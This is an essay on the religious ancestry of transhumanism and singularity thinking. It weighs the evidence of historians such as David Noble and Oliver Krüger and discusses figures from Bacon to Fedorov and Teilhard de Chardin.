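# Historians on the Religious Ancestry of Transhumanism and AI Futurism

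## What it means to trace transhumanism to religion

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use science and technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and their present level of intelligence. The organised movement dates from the late 1980s, when a small group in California began publishing a magazine. But several historians and scholars of religion argue that its hopes are older and come from religion, chiefly Christian teaching about resurrection and a perfect age to come. They make a similar argument about the hope or fear of superintelligent AI that often accompanies transhumanism. Transhumanists themselves usually trace the movement to the Enlightenment.

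Superintelligence here means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning: AI systems that reached the human level could develop systems that surpass it, and the process would then be out of human control. People use the word loosely, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) counts at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity. In the study of religion, eschatology is teaching about the last things, such as the end of history, judgement and resurrection. Millenarianism is the expectation of a coming age of perfection on earth, which in Christianity is the thousand-year reign of Christ.

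People assert the religious link for different reasons. Critics tend to use it to discredit transhumanism. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the essayist Sam Kahn (2026) likens Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 to a preacher telling followers to tithe now because the millennium is coming. Àlex Gómez-Marín, in *The false religion of transhumanism*, argues that the movement only poses as a technological programme.

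Some believers welcome the link between transhumanism and religion. Michael Baggot, a professor of bioethics in Rome, has argued that transhumanist hopes of salvation borrow heavily from both orthodox and heretical Christianity. Lincoln Cannon replied in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024). Cannon co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and has published a chapter called "Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism". He thinks his faith requires transhumanism, so he has little reason to take a resemblance between the two as a criticism.

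Historians such as David Noble and scholars of religion such as Oliver Krüger are trying to explain why these particular expectations took hold. Christopher Coenen is too. According to the Critical Posthumanism Network's summary, he treats transhumanism as an expression of "displaced eschatological needs".

### Four kinds of link

Saying that one movement "descends from" another can mean several things. The two may share a word, or their ideas may resemble each other. There may be a record that someone in the later movement read or knew the earlier writers. Or people and institutions may have continued from one into the other without a break. Some of these connections are much stronger evidence than others. Chemistry and alchemy make a convenient test case because few people now have a stake in the answer.

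A shared name does not establish shared beliefs. "Chemistry" and "alchemy" both go back to the Arabic *al-kīmiyā*, and seventeenth-century writers used them more or less interchangeably, but that would still be true if chemists had rejected everything the alchemists believed and kept only the name. For transhumanism the shared word is even weaker evidence, because several people seem to have coined it separately. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, lists Dante's *transhumanare*, a religious term for passing beyond the human, then T. S. Eliot's "transhumanized", then a 1957 chapter by the biologist Julian Huxley. More, who gave the modern movement its first definition, says that he coined the term independently for a 1990 essay. If he is right, its resemblance to Dante's word is a coincidence and does not show that the movement descends from Dante.

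Resemblance between ideas is interesting but easy to misuse as evidence of ancestry, because two ideas can be closely alike without one having come from the other. Alchemists had wanted to change one element into another for centuries. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive thorium was turning into a different element, but they discovered this by measuring radioactivity, without help from any alchemist's recipe.

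Much of the polemic about AI and religion rests on resemblances of this sort. Henry Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, compares the AI industry's visionaries to the alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the Philosopher's Stone. He quotes a character in an Anthony Powell novel who says the alchemist's dream "in every age" was to be rich and young for ever and never die. But if people in every age have wanted this, two groups who say they want it need not have learned it from each other. A resemblance is stronger evidence of influence when it is more specific. A shared wish for long life is almost no evidence, but a shared timetable of catastrophe, judgement and a thousand years of peace would need explaining.

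When reading or personal contact is documented, a historian can say who taught what to whom. Robert Boyle, long celebrated as a founder of modern chemistry, learned a good deal of his laboratory practice in the 1650s from George Starkey, a working alchemist who described his own procedures in letters to Boyle. Evidence of reading alone would not be enough, since people read many things they reject. Boyle is a good case because he used what he learned and went on trying to make gold himself. The arguments over the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Huxley depend mostly on this type of evidence.

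Continuity of people and institutions is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on what anybody admits to having read. Furnaces, stills and methods of assaying metal passed from alchemists to chemists, often along with the people who worked them. But people in a workshop can change their beliefs about gold while still using the same stills.

Transhumanism's institutional record is short and fairly clear. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, dates the first issue of *Extropy* magazine to 1988 and the Extropy Institute to 1992. Max More founded both with Tom Morrow, and they used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Their followers called themselves Extropians and gathered mainly on an email list. Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*,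 writes that the Association formed after the Institute dissolved, but Bostrom named the Institute's current president in 2005, so the two bodies overlapped for years.

The movement's membership can be traced back before 1988 to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, and to clubs for space enthusiasts. Farman describes cryonics as the place where the later movement's members first gathered, and says that many people from a space group called L-5 joined the Extropy Institute. None of these groups was a church or a sect. Religious ideas could still have reached the movement by other routes, such as books or the general culture, but anyone who argues for religious descent has to find those routes.

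### Descent and classification

Even if transhumanism descends from religion, that would not show that it is religious. Chemistry has all four links to alchemy, but chemists are not alchemists. Religious ancestry isn't necessary for being a religion either, since someone could found a new religion with little or no religious ancestry.

Writers on both sides blur the difference between inheriting ideas from religion and being a religion. The transhumanist John Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, rejects the charge that the movement is "just another religion". He grants that transhumanists want some of the same things as believers, including infinite being and infinite bliss, but says that they mean to get them through science, whereas religion offers superstition. Even if he is right, the movement could have inherited those desires from Christianity. Kahn makes the opposite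 move, concluding from a likeness between Bostrom's writing about simulated worlds and belief in an all-seeing God that technofuturism *is* a religion. Whether it is one depends on the definition of "religion", on which scholars disagree, and tracing its ancestry will not settle the question.

### The secular history

Bostrom and More have also written the best-known insider histories of transhumanism. Both trace the movement to the Enlightenment, and their case is stronger than critics often acknowledge.

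Bostrom starts with the wish to escape death, which appears in the Sumerian epic of King Gilgamesh, who finds a herb of immortality and loses it to a snake. If the wish is that old and widespread, it is not distinctively Christian, and the question is how it became a programme of research. Bostrom's answer is "rational humanism", by which he means the tradition that relies on empirical science and critical reason, rather than revelation, for knowledge and morality.

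Bostrom then turns to Francis Bacon, whose *Novum Organum* (1620) proposed an empirical method of inquiry and who wanted to use science to master nature and improve human life. The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described man as a machine. Bostrom infers that if people consist of matter that obeys the ordinary laws of physics, then in principle one can learn to alter them as one alters other things. At the end of the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet asked whether medicine might one day extend life with no fixed limit, so that people died only from accidents or a slow wearing-out, though he added that man would not become immortal. After Darwin, it was easier to see present-day humanity as an early phase in a longer development. A reader could accept each of these steps without holding any view about God.

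The part about AI has, if anything, a more secular origin. Bostrom cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" ahead. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good developed the idea into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument's premises contain no theology, though one can challenge it on technical grounds, for instance by asking whether each round of improvement gets harder than the last.

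The secular account also explains the timing well. Christians had hoped for resurrection for some nineteen centuries without expecting computers to bring it about, and Good published about twenty years after the first electronic computers. An old hope can't by itself explain why a new expectation appeared when it did. Bostrom acknowledges an "eschatological version" of the singularity, which runs from Teilhard through the physicist Frank Tipler, but says it has not caught on among transhumanists.

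More denies the resemblances. Critics keep saying that transhumanists want perfection or paradise. He answers in *H+*, an essay on the Metanexus site, that they want continual improvement with no end state, and that he coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to utopia. He concedes that some believers in the singularity may be prone to a kind of magical thinking. Other critics see uploading a mind to a computer as belief in a soul that can leave the body. More replies that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think that a mind is a pattern of causes and effects that must run on something physical, whether a brain or a machine. He also cites a 2005 pilot study in which people with stronger religious attitudes were less inclined to accept transhumanist ideas. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people believe now, and a movement can easily draw on a tradition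 that its members have rejected.

More once proposed a calendar that reflected this ancestry. In his Metanexus essay, he recalls suggesting, around the time he defined transhumanism, that people drop the Christian era and count from the publication of *Novum Organum*, so that 2009 would become 389 PNO, "Post Novum Organum". A similar idea was certainly circulating on the Extropians' email list by January 1997, when Ron Bijok (1997) complained in *Before Now* about a plan to replace the birth of Jesus with a more suitable reference point, though he names Galileo rather than Bacon. A calendar counted from a founding event copies the Christian one, but this is another case of resemblance, and the proposal is better evidence of how More wanted people to see the movement.

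The secular history has weaknesses of its own, since some of the precursors that transhumanists themselves name were religious believers. Both men prominently cite Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), which describes humans as free to shape themselves. In the passage they quote, God is speaking to Adam. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a talk to Mormon transhumanists, More openly introduced Pico as a religious humanist and a Christian. The list of precursors in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* also includes Fedorov, who was Russian Orthodox.

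Farman raises a different problem. Transhumanists claim humanism as their heritage, yet many of them also look forward to machine intelligence that will make humans obsolete. Humanism easily explains the desire for longer and healthier lives, but it is much less obvious how it leads anyone to welcome humanity's replacement.

Ingrid Dunér (2025) notes in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* that if transhumanism means any effort to push back human limits, its history can include everything from Gilgamesh to science fiction. She credits the sociologist James MacFarlane, who wrote *Transhumanism as a New Social Movement*, with the observation that transhumanists use narrative strategically, claiming ancestors who lived long before the movement existed. He dates the first explicit transhumanist programme to the last decades of the twentieth century.

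Transhumanists probably claim Bacon and Condorcet as ancestors because both are respectable. Bostrom says that the World Transhumanist Association wanted to be academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Having a motive doesn't make the history false, and religious transhumanists have just as good a reason to prefer ancestors of their own. But it is a reason to check which of the four links actually exists for each ancestor. More provides a clue about Pico, apparently without intending to. He recalls that a speaker named Reilly Jones brought Pico to the Extropians' attention at a conference in 1995, in a survey of the roots of their ideas. *Extropy* magazine was already seven years old by then, which suggests that the Extropians adopted Pico as an ancestor after their movement had formed.

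## Noble and Krüger on Christian hopes in technology and digital immortality

Francis Bacon is part of both the religious and the secular history of transhumanism. The transhumanist Max More wanted to count years from the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*. In the book's last aphorism, Bacon writes that humanity lost its innocence and its dominion over nature at the Fall, and that faith can partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. David Noble, a historian of technology at York University in Toronto, thought Western technologists had understood their work in roughly this way for a thousand years.

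Noble's book *The Religion of Technology* (1997) has one part on that history and another on atomic weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering. Noble was already known for a Marxist account of how corporate managers took control of science. In a passage quoted in George Scialabba's *Boston Globe* review, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Noble says he means "literally and historically" that technology and religion have evolved together, and that technology is still "suffused with religious belief". He does not mean that technology resembles a religion or has become one. Noble's conclusion depends on engineers' beliefs having driven their work, but "suffused" could mean only that many engineers have been believers.

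### A thousand years of useful arts

Early Christians were wary of technology. The medievalist Lynn White cites Augustine, who marvelled at human ingenuity but worried about poisons, weapons and military machines. Noble writes that this attitude changed in the ninth century, at the court of Charlemagne's grandson, Charles the Bald. The philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught there that the mechanical arts were "man's links with the Divine", a phrase Felix Stalder quotes in his review of *The Religion of Technology*. On this view, people had this knowledge in Eden and sin obscured it, so anyone who recovered some of it became a little more godlike. A Christian could now approach God by working on the world instead of withdrawing from it. Benedictine monks, who already treated manual labour as a religious duty, built watermills, windmills, clocks and forges.

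Erigena did not say when his restoration would come, but Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in southern Italy, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and believed that the third was at hand. After that, people could take an increase in knowledge as a sign that the last age was coming, and could hope to speed its arrival. Noble summarizes the twelfth-century change as "Technology now became . . . eschatology" (quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* review *Of God and the Machine*).

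He then follows the hope of recovering Adam's knowledge through the Franciscan Roger Bacon and the Renaissance humanists to Francis Bacon and the natural philosophers of seventeenth-century England. Many of these men were devout Protestants, and according to Stalder, they wanted to know not only what Adam had known about nature but also how God had designed it. Isaac Newton saw himself as a prophet and had no interest in putting his discoveries to practical use, which makes him an awkward figure in a history of technology.

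The Freemasons carried the idea from natural philosophers to engineers. Alex Trotter's review, also called *The Religion of Technology* (1998), gives the fullest summary of this stage. Freemasonry grew out of stonemasons' guilds and shared members with England's new scientific circles, and Masons pictured God as an architect. Noble ties Freemasonry to the rise of civil engineering and to the École Polytechnique in Paris, and through the school to Auguste Comte, who called himself the Bacon of the nineteenth century. In the United States the engineers worked among Protestants who expected the millennium. Noble thought that enthusiasm for machines and an "earnest popular expectation of Jesus Christ's return" were often found in the same Americans (quoted on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, 2011).

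If all this holds, Noble has shown a succession of people and institutions as well as a resemblance between ideas. But some of the links are much stronger than others. Masons and fellows of the Royal Society knew each other, whereas Erigena and a Victorian railway engineer may have had little in common beyond the Bible.

### Bombs, rockets and genes

Space flight is the best supported of Noble's four modern cases. Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, became a born-again Christian after moving to America and said that God wanted the gospel taken to other worlds. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis on Christmas Eve 1968, and Trotter notes that the reading was planned well in advance. The next year Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon with a kit from his pastor. These were sincere acts by people at the centre of the programme, but they don't explain why the American government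 funded it. That decision had a lot to do with competition with the Soviet Union.

Atomic weapons are the weakest case. Winston Churchill called the bomb "the Second Coming in Wrath", but many people have compared nuclear war with Armageddon, and Stalder points out that the pressure of a world war left the bomb project little room for other motives.

In genetic engineering, Noble pointed to Francis Collins, then director of the Human Genome Project and a member of an evangelical scientists' association, and to scientists' habit of calling the genome the "holy grail" of genetics. Trotter reports that Noble was struck by the survival of medieval Christian mythology in a field with so many Jews and atheists. Christian ideas may still shape people who don't believe them, but it's at least as likely that "holy grail" has become a stock phrase for something valuable and hard to get.

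### "The Immortal Mind"

Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", starts with René Descartes, who held that the mind was separate from the body and complained that the body "is always a hindrance to the mind in its thinking". If a mind can think without a body, one can ask how to free it. His successors tried to reduce thought to exact rules, which a machine could carry out. Noble follows them through George Boole, who turned logic into algebra, to Bertrand Russell and A. N. Whitehead, who tried to derive mathematics from logic.

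The funding, though, came from the military. According to Trotter's summary, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann started out in wartime weapons research or codebreaking, and Marvin Minsky, the most prominent promoter of AI in the next generation, worked for the Pentagon's research agency. Noble knew this well, and presented the military as funding people who had larger dreams of their own.

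Noble documents those dreams mainly through quotations. The longest selection of them outside his book is in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, expected people to copy their minds into computers, and reasoned that with enough copies in different places "our permanent death would be unlikely". He thought intelligence would eventually spread from the sun and turn the universe into a thinking thing. Edward Fredkin, who taught courses at MIT and Stanford on "saving the world", hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace. A researcher in artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in software, said "I am God to the universes I create". Pamela McCorduck, who chronicled the field, described AI as "our reach for the transcendent". The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker thought it was humanity's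 manifest destiny to "pass the torch of life and intelligence on to the computer".

The quotations show that some well-known people around AI hoped to escape death and used religious language to talk about it. Most of the quotations show only a resemblance to religious ideas. The artificial-life researcher is describing what it's like to write a simulation, and people can wish for world peace without drawing on theology. McCorduck and Rucker wrote about the future of machines more than they built them, so their phrases are little evidence of what went on in laboratories.

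Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, comes closest to making the link explicit. He referred to the "Judeo-Christian tradition" and argued that belief in survival after death is compatible with the idea that minds arise from physical processes, since something other than a brain could support the same mind. Noble pairs this with the idea that if Christ rose in a new body, a person might rise in a machine. But Crevier did not say that he or anyone else had derived the physical view of the mind from the belief in survival after death.

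Noble also mentions, with some amusement, that von Neumann, Wiener and Minsky all believed they were descended from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who according to legend brought a clay figure, the Golem, to life. The legend is Jewish, so it fits rather badly into an account of Christian millenarianism.

### Noble's politics and Barnes's objections

Noble drew a political conclusion from this history. He thought that modern technologies so often fail to meet basic human needs because their makers were never really trying to meet them and wanted instead to rise above them. He also thought this kind of salvation was meant only for men, and only for an elite that had served the powerful since the Middle Ages. In an appendix he argues that women had nothing to recover, since Eve was never thought to have had Adam's perfection. He wrote that "the technological pursuit of salvation has become a threat to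 our survival." He wanted to turn technology to humbler and more humane ends, though Trotter found him vague about how.

This conclusion depends on whether religious hopes drive technology. If they do, giving them up might change what engineers build. If engineers and their patrons want the machines anyway and the religion comes afterwards, giving it up would change very little.

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies at the University of Dayton, thinks the second is more likely. In his review for Metanexus, he suggests that people have always wanted better tools and have justified them in whatever terms their culture supplied. In medieval Europe the terms were Christian, and a man who studied mechanics or nature had good reason to use them, because people might otherwise suspect him of worldliness or even magic. Barnes predicts that people will justify technology on religious grounds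 in religious periods but not in less religious ones. He thinks Noble's evidence supports no more than this, which would explain why, in his view, Noble struggles once he reaches the twentieth century.

Barnes also argues that Joachim of Fiore's prophecies can't have inspired the horse collar, the increase in windmills or new methods of making glass, because these all came before him. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Noble's story begins with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. The windmills are also a poor example, since the earliest firmly dated ones in western Europe are from the 1180s, when Joachim was already writing. White finds an approving attitude to technology in the early ninth century, which supports Noble's dating but also means that Erigena may have been expressing an attitude that already existed. By Scialabba's account, the theological change in Noble's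 story may itself have happened because the horse collar and the iron plough had transformed daily life in northern Europe, so the tools may have come first.

His objection about proportion is harder to answer. Noble names devout astronauts and engineers, but readers can't tell what share of all astronauts and engineers they made up. The same is true of the biologists, and of the people who proposed and paid for their projects. In a country where most people are Christian, one would expect to find many Christians at NASA, as at any other large employer.

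Noble's evidence refutes the old story of a permanent war between religion and technology. It also shows that many important figures, from Erigena to Aldrin, sincerely understood their work in Christian terms. It can't show that the work would have gone differently without those beliefs, because he offers few comparisons. Trotter notes that he leaves out ancient Greece and medieval Islam and mentions the Soviet space programme only in passing. The Soviet programme is surely the case to look at, since an officially atheist state put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, though Fedorov's religious ideas about settling space complicate even this comparison.

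### Krüger's posthumanists

Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, works on a much smaller scale. His study began as a doctoral thesis and was published in German in 2004. A revised edition followed in 2019, and a shorter, updated English edition, *Virtual Immortality*, in 2021. He traces how particular authors took up earlier ideas, and follows those ideas through science, popular books, film and fiction.

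Krüger distinguishes transhumanism from what he calls technological posthumanism. His 2021 article *"The Singularity is near!"* traces transhumanism to 1960s California and to the futurist FM-2030, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and the cryonics promoter Robert Ettinger. Transhumanists deal with practical matters such as diets, drugs and prostheses, and they still see humans as the ones who develop. The posthumanists began publishing in the mid-1980s and drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They expect robots and AI to take over evolution, with human immortality as a welcome side effect.

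Krüger names four main posthumanists. Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described a robot surgeon scanning a brain layer by layer and replacing each layer with a program, until the patient wakes up in a computer and the old body dies. Minsky supplied the underlying view of a person as an information-processing machine. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that life must spread through the universe and that computing power will become infinite at the universe's final moment, making it possible to simulate everyone who has ever lived. He took the idea of a final "Omega Point" from Teilhard and identified it with God. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and former student of Minsky's, predicted in 1999 that humans and machines would merge by 2099, and in 2005 dated the singularity to 2045.

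The distinction helps answer Farman's question of how a movement that claims humanist ancestors could look forward to human obsolescence. On Krüger's account, two groups with different origins have merged, and the one that welcomes humanity's replacement offers immortality in exchange. But he separates the groups a little too sharply. He says that before the early 2000s the four posthumanists did not refer to transhumanism or its themes at all. Yet in a footnote to his earlier article, *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (Krueger 2005, as the journal spelled his name), he records that Minsky attended transhumanist congresses and had sat on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, the cryonics organisation, since 1997.

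In that earlier article, from 2005, Krüger warned against finding religion everywhere. Several European philosophers had called the posthumanists Gnostics, after ancient sects that held the material world to be evil and the mind to be a piece of God trapped in it. Krüger went back to the texts and found that the posthumanists were materialists who did not believe in souls. They considered the body obsolete, like vinyl records after the compact disc, but not evil. Unlike the ascetic Gnostics, they also had no wish to give up bodily pleasures, and Moravec and Tipler both promised excellent sex in the virtual world. Krüger concluded that their arguments were "not Gnostic but utilitarian", because they wanted faster and more efficient information processing.

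Krüger gives a good example of how the mistake happens. A computer scientist had called virtual reality the holy grail of his field, meaning that perfect simulation would probably never be achieved. The philosopher Michael Heim took the metaphor as a sign of virtual reality's esoteric essence and went on to discuss King Arthur and Wagner's *Parsifal*. The same criticism applies to Noble's remarks about the genome as holy grail.

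### Progress and salvation

By 2021 Krüger saw more religion in posthumanism, mainly because of what Kurzweil had written since. Krüger argues that the singularity has some of the structure of the Christian end of days. In both, humanity as we know it ends, and so do age, illness and death. Signs announce the event in advance, through prophecies and disasters in the Book of Revelation and through a list of technical milestones in Kurzweil. The resemblance therefore includes part of the sequence of events as well as the hope of escaping death. But Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas nobody is supposed to be able to see past the singularity. The posthumanists also offer immortality to everyone living, while in most Christian teaching salvation depends on how God judges a person's conduct.

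Part of the timetable may also reflect the forecasters' hope of living to see immortality, a simpler explanation than the influence of the Book of Revelation. Krüger cites Pattie Maes, an MIT professor who noticed in the early 1990s that her colleagues tended to predict that immortality would arrive when they were about seventy.

Krüger devotes a chapter of *Virtual Immortality* to "Secular Progress and Christian Salvation History". Scholars, most famously Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg, have long debated whether belief in progress is a secular idea or a Christian one with God removed. Krüger thinks this debate separates the secular and the Christian too sharply. Eighteenth-century French champions of progress were often anticlerical, but most British ones, including the chemist Joseph Priestley, saw progress as God's plan and believed that people had a duty to advance it. In America, he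 argues, Christian expectation was the main force behind the idea of progress. So transhumanists who trace their movement to the Enlightenment may still be tracing it to religious ideas.

Kurzweil's central claim, that progress accelerates, has this kind of double ancestry. Edward Gibbon wrote in the eighteenth century that progress had been "infinitely slow in the beginning" and had then picked up speed. The German scholar of religion Ernst Benz found the same expectation in Christian accounts of salvation, where events speed up towards the end. Noble and Krüger both build on Benz, so where they agree about Christian influence, their conclusions are not entirely independent. The new element in the singularity, according to Krüger, is the barrier that no one can see beyond. He traces it to the physics of black holes and to the American myth of the frontier, which goes back partly to the Puritans.

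Krüger concluded in 2021 that the singularity is a cultural idea more than a technological one, and that through it "a religious teleology", a belief that history is heading towards salvation, has crept into transhumanism and posthumanism. He placed Tipler at the Christian end of a spectrum and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the atheist end, with Kurzweil somewhere between. He ended by quoting a character in a Charles Stross novel who calls the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds", a joke that is cruder than his own analysis.

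Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, thought Krüger should have gone further. In a review of *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, Prohl (2023) quotes his statement that the question cannot be whether these movements are a religion. Krüger wanted to know what they do with "religion", but Prohl replies that his discussion still comes down to whether they are one, and she says they are. She suspects that the religious appeal of these visions protects them from criticism. She also found him too polite. Krüger had mocked the posthumanists' virtual paradise as the banal dream of ageing men, but denied that he was calling them misogynists. Prohl asks what else they could be. She also wanted better evidence that such ideas influence the AI industry, which is close to what Barnes had asked of Noble.

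Noble covers a thousand years of technology and relies on what its makers said about God. Krüger covers about half a century in detail, looks further back when an idea requires it, and reads whole arguments where Noble often quotes a striking sentence. Krüger can therefore say which writers the religious ideas reached and which they didn't, but his results apply to only a few writers and can't support a judgement on Western technology as a whole. Kurzweil's upbringing shows how differently the two men work. He was raised a Unitarian, and American Universalists, whose church later merged with the Unitarians, had taught since 1803 that God would save everyone. Noble, who emphasized the astronauts' churchgoing, would probably have treated that background as significant. Krüger mentions it but advises against giving it much weight, because other believers in the singularity reached the same conclusion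 without such an upbringing.

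## What the record shows about Fedorov, Teilhard and Huxley

Nikolai Fedorov, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Julian Huxley all appear on lists of transhumanism's founders. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, Teilhard was a Jesuit, and Huxley was an atheist who wanted to start a religion, so a historian who could tie the movement to them would have a good case that it descends from religion. But their appearance on these lists is weak evidence of descent unless later transhumanists had read them.

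### Fedorov and the common task

Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian who thought humanity's "common task" was to bring back everyone who had ever died. Asif Siddiqi sets out his reasoning in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016). Fedorov saw Christianity as above all a religion of resurrection. Most Christians expect God to raise the dead at the end of history, but Fedorov thought people had to do it themselves because they had a duty to imitate Christ. He meant this literally. People would have to use science to find the particles that dead bodies had broken up into and put them back together. He thought they could not cure any of society's other ills until they had overcome death.

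This plan requires space travel, because some of the particles would have scattered beyond the Earth and people would have to collect them from the moon, the planets and the stars. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live, and Fedorov cited Malthus's warnings about population. He wanted people to control the weather and eventually to steer the Earth itself like a spaceship. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism*, he also hoped to transform human nature "toward its deification". Orthodox theologians commonly describe salvation as deification, or sharing in the life of God.

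Like Fedorov, transhumanists want to conquer death, remake the body and settle space. But they mostly hope to save people who are alive now or who are frozen soon after death, whereas Fedorov believed in a duty to all the dead.

Few people could have read Fedorov's own writings. He published nothing in his lifetime. Three years after he died, two disciples printed 480 copies of a first volume, and a second followed in 1913, but they gave the books to interested intellectuals rather than selling them. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky knew and admired some of his ideas. In the 1920s a group called the Biocosmists campaigned for immortality, and when Lenin died they announced a programme to resurrect him. Yet Siddiqi writes that, outside Fedorov's small circle of followers, nobody who pursued immortality in those years named him as an influence.

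Popular histories usually connect Fedorov to rockets through Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the provincial schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of space travel in 1903. Siddiqi says only that Tsiolkovsky "might have met" Fedorov as a teenager and that some of Tsiolkovsky's later writing sounds like Fedorov's. Tsiolkovsky published religious and mystical reasons for settling space, so religion mattered to him whether or not Fedorov influenced him, but its influence is hard to trace beyond him. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik, read the popular science writer Yakov Perelman. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that put Yuri Gagarin in orbit, said that one of Perelman's books had set him on the right course. In 1970 Mikhail Tikhonravov, another architect of the programme, lectured on Tsiolkovsky's vision of the future. He left Tsiolkovsky's reasons for going into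 space to a footnote about unpublished manuscripts, although Tsiolkovsky had published many of those reasons. The Soviet space programme is therefore an awkward comparison for David Noble's claim that Christian hopes drove Western technology.

The label "Russian cosmism," which Fedorov never used, makes him look more influential than he was. According to *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, participants in a conference series on Tsiolkovsky first grouped the cosmists together in the late 1960s. Michael Hagemeister was the first Western scholar to mention the concept, in a 1989 monograph. e-flux calls the name "a contested label" from the last years of the Soviet Union and describes cosmism as a descendant of the Western Enlightenment, the ancestry that secular transhumanists claim for themselves.

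People labelled cosmists did not necessarily influence each other. According to The Conversation, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky built on Fedorov's vision, but Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky had probably never heard of him. Ilya Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, complains that Hagemeister makes cosmism too political, and points out that its main figures often held opposite political views. Some definitions of cosmism are so broad that they leave out religion. Filosofia's *Cosmism* defines it as "a philosophy of active evolutionism", in which the human mind can and must regulate the laws of nature. Most transhumanists would fit that definition, whether or not they had heard of Fedorov.

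It is still unclear whether Western transhumanists read Fedorov before they named him as an ancestor. George Young (2012), in *Russian Cosmists*, counts "Scientific Immortalism" among cosmism's present-day offshoots, but that doesn't show what Californians were reading in the 1980s. They could have read Young's English introduction to Fedorov, published in 1979. The little that is known of their reading suggests other sources. In 1990 Max More printed a list of books that he thought embodied the Extropians' ideas, and the titles that Dunér reports from it are all by twentieth-century American writers. The cryonics promoter Robert Ettinger had sketched his own history of the quest in 1972, from Gilgamesh through various Eastern sages and Nietzsche to himself. On this evidence transhumanists probably adopted Fedorov late, as they did Pico, though one early citation would be enough to change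 that conclusion.

### From the noosphere to the Omega Point

Teilhard (1881–1955) has a better-documented connection to the movement. He was a palaeontologist and a priest, and he tried to show that evolution was heading towards God. The Catholic Church did not allow him to publish these ideas, and his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out in French only in the year he died.

Teilhard measured a thing's complexity by how many parts it has and how tightly they are linked. Matter has become more complex over time, from atoms to molecules, cells and animals with brains. Teilhard thought that consciousness increases with complexity, and he attributed a faint inner life even to particles. James Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, also lists "critical thresholds" among Teilhard's four main ideas. Evolution crossed one such threshold when consciousness became able to reflect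 on itself in humans. After that, Teilhard argued, evolution continued as minds connected with each other through society and technology. He called the result the noosphere, a layer of thought growing over the living earth. Since minds were drawing closer together, he expected them eventually to converge on a single supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. He identified the Omega Point with Christ and thought it had to exist already in order to unite everything else, so evolution could not produce it by itself.

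Teilhard's argument is weakest where it predicts the future from the past. Even if complexity has increased for billions of years, people could still destroy themselves next century. Teilhard mentioned microbes, war and sterility among the ways humanity might end, but said he had "higher reasons" for being sure it wouldn't. The biologist Peter Medawar, whose 1961 attack Dunér describes, called most of Teilhard's book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits".

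Eric Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues in detail that Teilhard was a forerunner all the same. Teilhard hoped that people would learn to control heredity and improve their own brains. He described radio, television and computers as parts of a worldwide "super-Brain". He also thought that technical progress was accelerating, and Steinhart believes he was almost certainly the first to discuss this acceleration leading to a kind of singularity. The theologian Ilia Delio disagrees, saying in a passage quoted on the P2P Foundation wiki that Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life, not transcend its limits through technology. His remarks about heredity and brains are hard to reconcile with this, but she is right that his goal differed from that of the transhumanists. He considered whether humanity might spread through space and decided it was a dead end. He expected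 minds to leave matter behind altogether, at a moment he identified with the Second Coming.

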